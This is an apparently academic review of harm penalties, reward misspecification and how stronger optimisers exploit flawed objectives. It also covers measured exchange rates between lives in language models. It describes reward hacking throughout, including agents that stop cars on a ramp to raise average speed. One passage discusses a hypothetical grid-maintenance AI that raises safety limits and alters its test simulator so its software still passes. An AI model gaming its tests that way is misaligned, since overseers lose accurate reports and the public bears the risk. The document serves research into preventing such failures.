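In the main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. The allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without treatment.

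| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive because of the treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An objective that subtracts points for each death scores the two treatments equally, however heavily it weights harm, because 20 patients die either way. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors consistently prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

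To capture this preference, they define harm by comparison with a default action, such as giving no treatment. An action harms people to the extent that they would have been better off under the default:

$$h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\; U(\text{outcome under the default}) - U(\text{actual outcome})\}\right]$$

U measures the person's welfare, and E averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit is the same comparison in reverse, and benefit minus harm always equals the total gain in welfare over the default. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so a system that maximises welfare alone will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

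The proposed objective penalises harm separately:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The system accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for more than 1 + λ units of benefit.

Penalising harm is different from avoiding risk. Richens and colleagues imagine an investor who puts 80 dollars into shares and expects a return of 100, give or take 100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed 10 dollars, or cancel the investment and return the 80. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It either changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because its objective treats losses from the market and losses from its own decisions alike. An assistant that penalises harm, with her original investment as the default, makes the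 trade if the weight on harm, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20, so the size of the weight still matters a great deal.

They also applied the objective to doses of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related conditions, using a statistical model based on clinical trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day, but at λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. A somewhat lower dose would reduce expected harm by 90 per cent and the effect by only 2 per cent. The absolute reduction in harm is small, because on the model's published parameters expected harm at 19.3 milligrams is only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.

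### Why scoring outcomes can fail after a shift

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Almost every harm penalty described so far is of this kind. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another available action offers at least as much expected welfare with less expected harm.

The central theorem applies when there is a default and at least two other actions, and each action's best possible result is better for the person than any other action's worst. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would violate this second condition. When both conditions hold, then for every factual objective, the link between actions and outcomes can change in such a way that maximising the objective can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the system is retrained in the new conditions.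 If the objective is the person's own welfare, the theorem requires only one alternative to the default.

Two imaginary hospitals illustrate the proof. In both, half of untreated patients survive, 80 per cent survive on either treatment, and treatment 2 kills 10 of every 100 patients who take it, all of whom would have survived untreated. At the North hospital, the 20 in 100 who die on treatment 1 would have died anyway, so treatment 1 is less harmful than treatment 2. At the South hospital, all 20 would have survived untreated, so treatment 1 is more harmful.

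The two hospitals have identical records of treatments and deaths, so a factual objective must give the same scores in both. Favouring treatment 1 leads to the strictly harmful choice in the South, favouring treatment 2 leads to it in the North, and scoring them equally permits the wrong choice in both. A designer could correct the choice in the North by subtracting extra points for deaths after treatment 2, but the same penalty would be a mistake in the South.

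Richens and colleagues prove that their own objective never favours a strictly harmful action in any environment, as long as λ is positive. But using it requires knowing which patients would have lived without treatment, and the hospitals' records don't contain that information. When the causes are unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest level of harm consistent with the data. For a treatment that patients either survive or don't, this is the share who survive without treatment or the share who die with it, whichever is smaller. Here that gives 20 per cent for both treatments, so the system cannot choose between them. Someone would have to find out how the patients died, for example by looking for signs of an allergic reaction.

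The theorem shows that a harmful shift exists, but not how often one occurs. It also concerns choices where avoiding harm does not reduce expected welfare. In the two hospitals, the same number of patients die whichever treatment the system picks, so the result matters only to someone who cares what caused the deaths.

### Choosing the default

The amount of harm can change with the default. If a doctor gives no treatment when treatment 1 is available, the harm is zero compared with doing nothing, but 30 deaths per 100 patients compared with treatment 1. Richens and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because a doctor has a duty to treat the patient and a passer-by does not. They leave the choice of default to whoever uses the definition. If the hospital cart's default were to stay in its bay, staying there would count as harmless, however long patients waited for their medicines.

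Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, prefer to measure harm against a default level of welfare rather than a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if it causes them to fall below that level when an alternative could have led to a better outcome. They object that comparing against a default action can hide real harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero, although the doctor plainly harmed the patient.

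Richens and colleagues reply that the natural comparison here is with no treatment, and that this comparison does show harm. In their view, the default is a baseline for comparison and need not be the morally right action. They object in turn to a companion paper by Beckers and colleagues, which measures the amount of harm. They say it counts treatment 1 as harmful to anyone it fails to save whom treatment 2 would have saved, even though treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would.

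Neither side offers a general rule, and a default that suits one place may not suit another. Beckers and colleagues point out that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Fixing the default in advance therefore creates the same problem as fixing the harm weight.

Updating the default can also cause problems. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical options for patients with latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics completely cure one in six and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

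Suppose a hospital switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current one. It would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so the same rule would send the hospital back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud count only how often harm occurs, while Richens and colleagues also count its size. Comparing every treatment with the same default would prevent this cycle, because each treatment would then have a single score, but the default could become outdated as medicine improves.

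### When less harm means more deaths

Many statisticians would reject the whole approach. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn respond to a related proposal by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others, calling it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment on outcomes that never happened. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen this way will generally lead to more deaths than one chosen for its expected results.

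A small change to the treatment example shows why. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 kills only 16 per cent of patients and cures the rest. It saves four more people per 100 than treatment 1, but 8 of the 16 who die would have lived without it. At λ = 1 it scores 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76, so the system still chooses treatment 1, which scores 0.80. The system would choose the better version of treatment 2 only if λ were below 0.5.

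Richens and colleagues intended this trade-off, since a positive λ means giving up some welfare to cause less harm. The definition leaves open the ethical question of whether causing less harm is worth four lives. The designer still has to set an exchange rate, now between deaths the system causes and deaths it prevents.

The approach has nevertheless been used in reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty proportional to the share of people who do worse than they would under a reference action. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the rate of harm to a quarter.

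Nobody can observe a real patient's outcomes under both treatments, so the harm rate depends on an assumption about how closely those outcomes are related. Suppose a new drug scores 2 points higher than the old one on average, and patients' scores on each drug have a standard deviation of 5. The formula that Li and colleagues use gives a harm rate of 39 per cent if a patient's scores on the two drugs are uncorrelated, and 19 per cent if the correlation is 0.9. The data are not enough to tell which rate is right, and Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. A designer who fixes the penalty must therefore also choose which harm rate to multiply it by.

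### Extending a learned reward to new objects

Treating everything new as a possible danger is wasteful when most new things resemble familiar ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to decide which familiar object each new one should be treated as. For example, a robot learns a reward for packing paintbrushes when someone shows it how to pack one for an art class. Later it finds modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. Only the clay belongs in the bag, even though the scrubber looks like a paintbrush and the toothbrush has a similar name.

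The person never states a goal, so the language model, GPT-4o, compares the person's demonstrations with other ways of moving through the same scene, such as the shortest path, and writes a short description of what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, the model judges whether it is relevant to that goal. The robot then treats a relevant object as the matching object from training and an irrelevant one as a distractor, without any change to the learned reward.

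Amin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. In one of the four tasks, the arm had to carry a mug without passing it over things that liquid could damage. A reward learned from a single laptop might protect only laptops, while a description such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics" would also cover a tablet.

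They then checked how often the reward favoured the better of two movements. On all four tasks, GIFT did better than methods that matched objects by appearance, by verbal description, or by asking a language model without giving it the inferred goal. It improved on the next best method by 20 per cent when packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and by 7 per cent when carrying the mug or sweeping items away from a spill. In a smaller test with a physical robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone with the valuables.

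GIFT depends on the language model describing the goal at the right level of generality, which varies unpredictably. It also has no measure of confidence and cannot decline to answer, so it lacks the caution that inverse reward design provides. The experiments supplied the robot with descriptions of the objects, but descriptions derived from a camera in a real building might be wrong.

None of the tasks involved a risk to people, and a harm weight would raise further problems. If the hospital cart learned its penalty from collisions with healthy staff, matching a frail patient to a staff member would keep the weight at 300, even though the injury could be far worse. If the language model classed an oxygen tube as a distractor, the cart would drive over it, as it would have under the original formula.

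## When the optimiser becomes more capable

An objective that has worked for years can fail when the hospital installs a better planner, even if the building, the patients and the harm weight stay the same. Suppose the medicine cart's formula still defines harm as contact with its bumper. The cart could drive fast at people so that they jump clear. This would score higher than any ordinary trip, because the cart would reach the ward sooner without touching anyone. If one manoeuvre in 100,000 works this way, a planner that compares 100 random manoeuvres has a 0.1 per cent chance of considering one. A planner that compares a million is almost certain to find one and use it. The designer's tests with the weaker planner would probably not have revealed the problem.

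### Nine flawed formulas and stronger learners

Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic test of this problem in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each, they wrote a formula for what the designer wants and called its score the true reward. They also wrote nine flawed formulas and called their scores proxy rewards. They trained systems on the flawed formulas and tracked the true reward as the systems became more capable.

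*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* increased capability mainly by enlarging the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. It also trained agents for longer in *Riverraid*, gave cars finer control over their acceleration, and gave the pandemic controller better information by testing more of the population. With larger networks, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them.

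| Flaw in the formula | Cases | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight on a term | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different measure of the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too small an area measured | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did less damage than wrong measures, but the sample is small and the researchers chose the flaws themselves. Whether a wrong weight does damage can also depend on how the optimiser improves. In *Riverraid*, giving too little weight to smooth flying caused no drop in the true reward as the networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

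The sudden falls came with changes in behaviour. In one traffic simulation, networks controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp, and the formula rewarded average speed instead of short journeys. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have expected the change.

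Checking how well the two rewards agreed would not have given much warning either, because in most cases the proxy and true rewards remained strongly correlated even while the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their choices with those of a smaller network that people had checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the pandemic policies, three detectors scored 45, 60 and 88 per cent. The one that scored 88 per cent scored only 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks.

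### Pandemic rules and insulin doses

The pandemic simulation modelled a population on data from Austin, Texas. Each day, a controller received test results but not the true number of infections. It could then tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions, which had five levels. The true reward balanced public health, the economy and political cost.

One flawed formula gave too little weight to health, the same kind of error as setting a harm weight too low, yet larger networks did not lower the true reward. Pan and colleagues do not explain why, but the best behaviour can stay the same over a wide range of weights, as it did for the cart at weights between 222 and 8,000.

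Another formula left out political cost, and here the true reward fell suddenly. The larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, before many people were visibly ill. They kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy was better if judged on health and the economy alone. It counted as a failure because the researchers had included political cost in the true reward, on the grounds that strict rules without clear signs of infection could provoke unrest.

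The insulin simulation also produced a failure, though one that benefited the patient's health. Every five minutes, a system decided how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its formula counted only the risk from unhealthy glucose levels, while the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin at 32 cents, so a plan costs the patient more if it uses over about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents. The true reward fell gradually in this case.

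These two results support the claim that a stronger optimiser sacrifices whatever the formula omits, but neither involved a formula that omitted the patient's or the public's health. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested the more worrying case by reversing the insulin experiment, so that the formula prioritised the cost of insulin and the true reward was health. An ordinary treatment policy scored −72,600 for health, while a system trained on the cost formula scored −599,000, a penalty about eight times as large.

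### Newer optimisers and attempts to restrain them

Stronger optimisers for these formulas already exist. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to search for policies. On Pan and colleagues' traffic and glucose rewards, the method scored substantially higher than the best policy that standard reinforcement learning found with the same amount of simulation. A designer who tested a formula with the older method has not tested the policies that the newer one finds, though a higher score is not harmful in itself.

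People's instructions often don't specify an exact formula. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses written descriptions of what the designer wants in these environments. One glucose description gives exact weights, counting one unit of a glucose risk score the same as one unit of insulin, and gives strict priority to preventing death. A more realistic pandemic description includes the line "Public health is the priority, but not at any cost." Many different weights would fit that sentence, and a weak optimiser might behave acceptably with most of them.

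Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a way to use a flawed formula safely. They started from a base policy, such as an existing treatment routine, and assumed that the formula correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy normally reaches. Strong optimisation pushes a new policy towards high scores in other situations, where the correlation may not hold. They therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the base policy, and compared penalties based on the actions the two policies choose in each situation with penalties based on how often they reach each situation. The table gives the true reward with the best version of each penalty.

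| Training method | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Flawed formula, no penalty | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Penalty for different actions | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Penalty for different situations | −10.2 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −2.7 | −43.4 |

The penalty for actions that differ from the base policy's prevented the worst results but brought almost no improvement over that policy. A system that gives slightly less insulin at each step changes its actions only a little, but over time the patient's glucose can move far outside the healthy range. The penalty for reaching situations that differ from the base policy's prevents that drift. It achieved about 86 per cent of the possible improvement for glucose, but only 21 per cent for the pandemic.

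These results overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a real designer cannot measure the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise this objection and plan for the worst case instead, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did in Lavaland. They consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the formula under the base policy, and use the worst-case score to choose which correlation to assume. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and comparable true rewards.

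One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms. In the pandemic example, the flawed formula gave infections a weight of 10, lighter restrictions 0.1 and smooth changes of policy 0.01. It left out political cost, which had a weight of 10 in the true reward. This version lost some of its advantage when the researchers tested the policies against worst cases that included such missing terms.

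### Why small errors in a formula matter

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a formula simpler than the true objective is rarely safe to optimise as hard as possible. It defines a pair of formulas as hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. If a system may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, then every pair is hackable unless the two formulas rank all policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same.

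For example, suppose the cart's designer writes a harm weight of 250 but would endorse 300. With either weight, the back route ranks first, the corridor second and staying in the bay last. Now add a policy that takes the back route on 95 per cent of trips and stays in the bay on the rest.

| Policy | Score at 250 | Score at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Back route | 7.75 | 7.70 |
| Corridor | 7.50 | 7.00 |
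| Back route on 95% of trips | 7.36 | 7.32 |

The corridor scores higher than the mixed policy under the written weight but lower under the endorsed weight. An optimiser that improved its score by moving from the mixed policy to the corridor would therefore make things worse.

But an optimiser that kept going would settle on the back route, which is best at both weights. A hackable formula can therefore still lead to the right behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. They also prove that if a system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always a non-trivial formula that differs from the true one and cannot be hacked. They conclude that designers should limit either the policies available to a system or how hard it optimises.

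### How much a safe objective must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that if a system is capable enough, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes will lead to catastrophe, because a safe one would have to contain an impractical amount of information. This is a stronger claim than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, which concerned formulas that leave something out, and it also covers formulas that include everything but score it inaccurately. The argument doesn't apply to objectives that judge actions instead of outcomes.

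In this model, an outcome is a complete history of what happens, such as every message and log entry over a system's lifetime. The true reward gives each outcome a value from −1 to 1, but the system receives only a proxy reward, fixed in advance. The system then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two extremes. The first is an uninformed policy, which is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but fairly harmless. The value of the best uninformed policy is its average true reward. The second extreme is a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen objective. It would rearrange the world to suit that objective,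 and people would probably find the result far worse than a robot on the floor. The model is meant for cases where the superintelligent robot's average true reward is close to zero.

The safety threshold is a level of true reward between these two extremes, and catastrophe means an average true reward below it. The average is taken over many possible environments and preferences, so it can fall below the threshold even if some cases don't end badly.

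The last term, attainability, is the highest probability with which a system that knows its environment could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Any one complete history has a tiny attainability because so many details would have to be possible at once.

Theorem 1 gives the least information that a safe proxy can contain:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{b}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-b}\right]$$

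Here I is the number of bits of information the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r\*, and V is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation, and p_att is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one in 100 outcomes is safe and the rest are unsafe, and the outcomes are divided at random into a million lists. In any given environment, the system can reach the outcomes on only one list, and the designer does not know in advance which one. The system picks the outcome on that list with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy contained no information, this outcome would be safe 1 per cent of the time. The expression in square brackets is the least information per list that can raise that probability to the threshold. Because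 the lists are unrelated, the designer has to supply that much information for each one.

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the expression in brackets is

$$0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.33$$

so the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits about the true reward. A single harm weight, stored as an ordinary computer number, can supply at most 32 or 64. The designer would need more than 36,000 such numbers, each carrying 64 bits of relevant information.

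The number of bits required depends far more on attainability than on the baseline term. Dividing attainability by ten raises the requirement from 2.33 million bits to 23.3 million, while dividing the baseline term by ten raises it to about 4 million.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI system that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy reward is based on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes periodic simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a reading exceeds a set limit. The system raises these limits to reduce the number of cuts, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. As with the vase and the lava, the designer could penalise each trick after discovering it, but could not list them all beforehand.

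### Whether one outcome tells us about another

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that flooding a ward on Monday was bad would give a designer no evidence about flooding it on Tuesday. A harm weight is meant to apply one judgement to many cases, so this assumption makes it almost worthless. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2.

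In Theorem 2, outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same true reward, so learning the reward of one reveals the reward of the rest, but the groups remain independent. The formula is the same as before, except that p_att is now the probability that a capable system can reach at least one outcome in the most attainable group.

How much this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable together. Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about one in 1,000, and the requirement falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2,330. Marklund and colleagues expect it to help less, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or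 none is. A group is then no more likely to be attainable than a single outcome, and the requirement stays at 2.33 million bits.

Their argument is plausible for groups of nearly identical histories, but people also make much broader judgements. If all histories in which "the system shuts down and nobody is hurt" formed one large group, a capable system could reach that group in almost any environment. The requirement would then be little more than 2.33 bits. The theorem would no longer rule out a safe proxy, although it wouldn't show that a designer had found one.

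The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to which outcomes are possible. That is questionable, since people form many of their preferences by living with what is possible.

An obvious objection is that modern systems learn their objectives from enormous amounts of human writing and from people's choices between answers, not from one handwritten number. The 2.33 million bits in the example above are only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. If researchers selected the pairs of answers without knowing people's preferences, each choice between two answers would supply at most one bit. The designer would then need at least 2.33 million choices, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

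Marklund and colleagues answer that the theorem applies however the designer obtains the proxy, and that realistic requirements are far larger. Only information about the true reward counts, so a huge collection of text may contain much less of it than its size suggests. They estimate that describing one outcome for the grid software might take terabytes. Because any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes.

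The estimate depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not simply on how long it takes to describe one. With a threshold of 0.5, the expression in brackets reaches one terabyte only if the baseline term is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe outcomes could be that rare among all possible histories, since most random ones would be meaningless noise. But a short rule can exclude noise if the system can generalise from that rule. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how well a learned objective generalises to outcomes nobody has seen. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

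Some experiments suggest that a designer can correct an objective with much less information. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a system on a flawed formula, then ask whether the system or a trusted policy behaves better. They use the answers to learn a correction that mainly lowers scores that were too high, and repeat the process for several rounds. In Pan and colleagues' environments, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch and performed at least as well as every alternative tested. A simulated judge, not people, made the comparisons.

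Repair is consistent with the theorem, which applies to an objective that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. Repair targets the mistakes that a particular system actually makes. Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest updating the objective during use, with feedback from the designer and questions from the system. But a very capable system could do serious harm before the first correction.

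The theorem also describes a system that searches for the best policy while it is in use. Many current systems instead run with parameters that were fixed before release. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems behave as if they were still maximising an objective.

### The benefit of limited optimisation

Designers can also keep the flawed objective and optimise it less strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can supply, optimising some proxy that contains no more than that amount, to some limited degree, gives a higher average true reward than the best uninformed policy. The proof requires that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies, which look equally good in advance, sometimes turn out to differ in quality.

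In their model, the system is equally likely to choose any of these policies when optimisation pressure is zero. As the pressure increases, the system shifts towards policies with higher proxy rewards, until it almost always picks the one with the highest. The probability of each policy is proportional to exp(pressure × proxy reward).

Suppose there are a million policies that nobody can tell apart in advance. Half are mediocre, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4. All but one of the rest are good, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. The last exploits a flaw in the formula, so its proxy reward is 10 and its true reward is −1.

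| Optimisation pressure | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 5.81 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 99% | 9.92 | −0.99 |

A little optimisation pressure helps, because the proxy separates good policies from mediocre ones and the exploit is still rare. Between 1 and 1.5 the true reward collapses, like the sudden drops in Pan and colleagues' experiments. The proxy reward improves at every step, so a designer who could see only that reward would miss the collapse.

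In practice, designers limit optimisation by keeping a system close to a base policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, or by stopping its training early. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a useful limit exists for some proxy, but not for the one a designer has written. It also doesn't specify how much optimisation is best, and the benefit at that amount may be very small. A stricter limit makes the exploit less likely but gives up some of the benefit that a more capable system could provide.

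## The exchange rates between lives found in language models

Someone chose the number in each of the systems described so far, but nobody writes a value for human life into a language model, which learns from large amounts of text and then from further training on how to answer. Its choices can still imply a value, just as a collision penalty implies how many crashes a designer would accept. If a model choosing between saving one person in Japan and ten in the United States picked each option equally often, we could say that it exchanges lives at ten to one. Anyone who wants to rely on such a rate, or correct it, first needs to know whether it comes from the model or from the way the question was asked.

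### How researchers calculate the rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes that included a fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

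They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so each utility has an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the gap is 0.5 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. A program adjusts the averages and spreads until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

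To compare lives, the team varied how many people from each country an outcome would save, and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

N is the number of people from country X. The exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose rescue has the same utility as rescuing one person from another country.

A harm weight counts the hundredth death the same as the first, but on this curve, going from 10 people to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10. A modest preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate. If every tenfold increase adds 0.5 for both countries, and saving one person in Japan scores 0.5 more than saving one in the United States, the exchange rate is ten people in the United States to one in Japan. With the spreads above, the model would still choose the person in the United States in 24 per cent of one-to-one comparisons.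 If a tenfold increase added only 0.25, the same one-to-one choices would give a rate of a hundred to one.

### What the rates looked like

In the most widely discussed result, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated one Japanese life as equal to roughly ten American lives. It ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also rated one atheist's life as equal to about ten Christian lives.

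Mazeika and colleagues argue that these are real values rather than noise, partly because the choices were consistent. A model contradicts itself if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, the chance of such a cycle was below 1 per cent. GPT-4o's utilities also changed little when the team translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question after a long software log.

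Newer models show similar patterns. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, the models rated people from sub-Saharan African countries far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

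Models' valuations of other things can run the opposite way. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compares how much compensation five models set for an extra hour of waiting in different countries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 set higher amounts for North America, Western Europe, Oceania, Saudi Arabia and Japan than for the rest of the world. Zhou and Ackerman tested earlier models from both families. Differences in local wages might explain these amounts, so the results for time and for lives don't strictly conflict, but nobody could have predicted one from the other.

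### What the question measures

One reader reran part of the experiment with the released code and argued that the models might not be weighing lives against each other. Each of the original options described one group being saved from a terminal illness, but not what would happen to the other group, so a model could treat the choice as one between two pieces of news. The reader suggested that news of someone in Nigeria recovering from malaria is simply good, while the same news about someone in the United States also suggests that malaria may be spreading there. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing the American's life less.

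The reader therefore rewrote the options so that each stated who would be saved and who would die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, although the exchange rates still weren't exactly one to one.

Mazeika replied that the team had meant the models to compare the states of the world that each option implied, so one would expect a wording that implied different states to give different utilities. He also thought the malaria example did not apply, because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses. He was defending the measurements, but his reply weakens the alarming reading of them. Most people who hear that a model trades ten American lives for one Japanese life will imagine a choice about who dies, and the rates shrank when the question made that choice explicit.

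In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) instead changed the permitted answers, asking GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean towards one country, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so they reproduced the general pattern of unequal values but not the ten-to-one figure.

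They conclude that the unequal values may come from the design of the test. But the forced choices still need explaining, because GPT-4o's choices favoured particular countries even after averaging over both orders of the options. A model with no preference could choose at random or always choose option A, and in either case this averaging would give every country the same score. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked outright.

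The effect of offering a neutral answer also varies between tests. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, models could reply that they preferred not to answer. This option rarely shifted their preferences by more than five percentage points, and when they did answer, they favoured much the same groups as they had without it.

A neutral option can help if the system can act on it, for example by drawing lots for a hospital bed. But the model may still be biased when it has to choose.

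Reasoning before answering may also affect the rates. Mazeika reported in the same exchange that it brought them much closer to one. He compared the models' values without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgements, and agreed that the models have no single utility function.

### The same choices in five settings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's valuations depend on the task it is doing. The models chose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, neutral setting, they answered the question without a writing task. In every setting, the models could reason briefly first.

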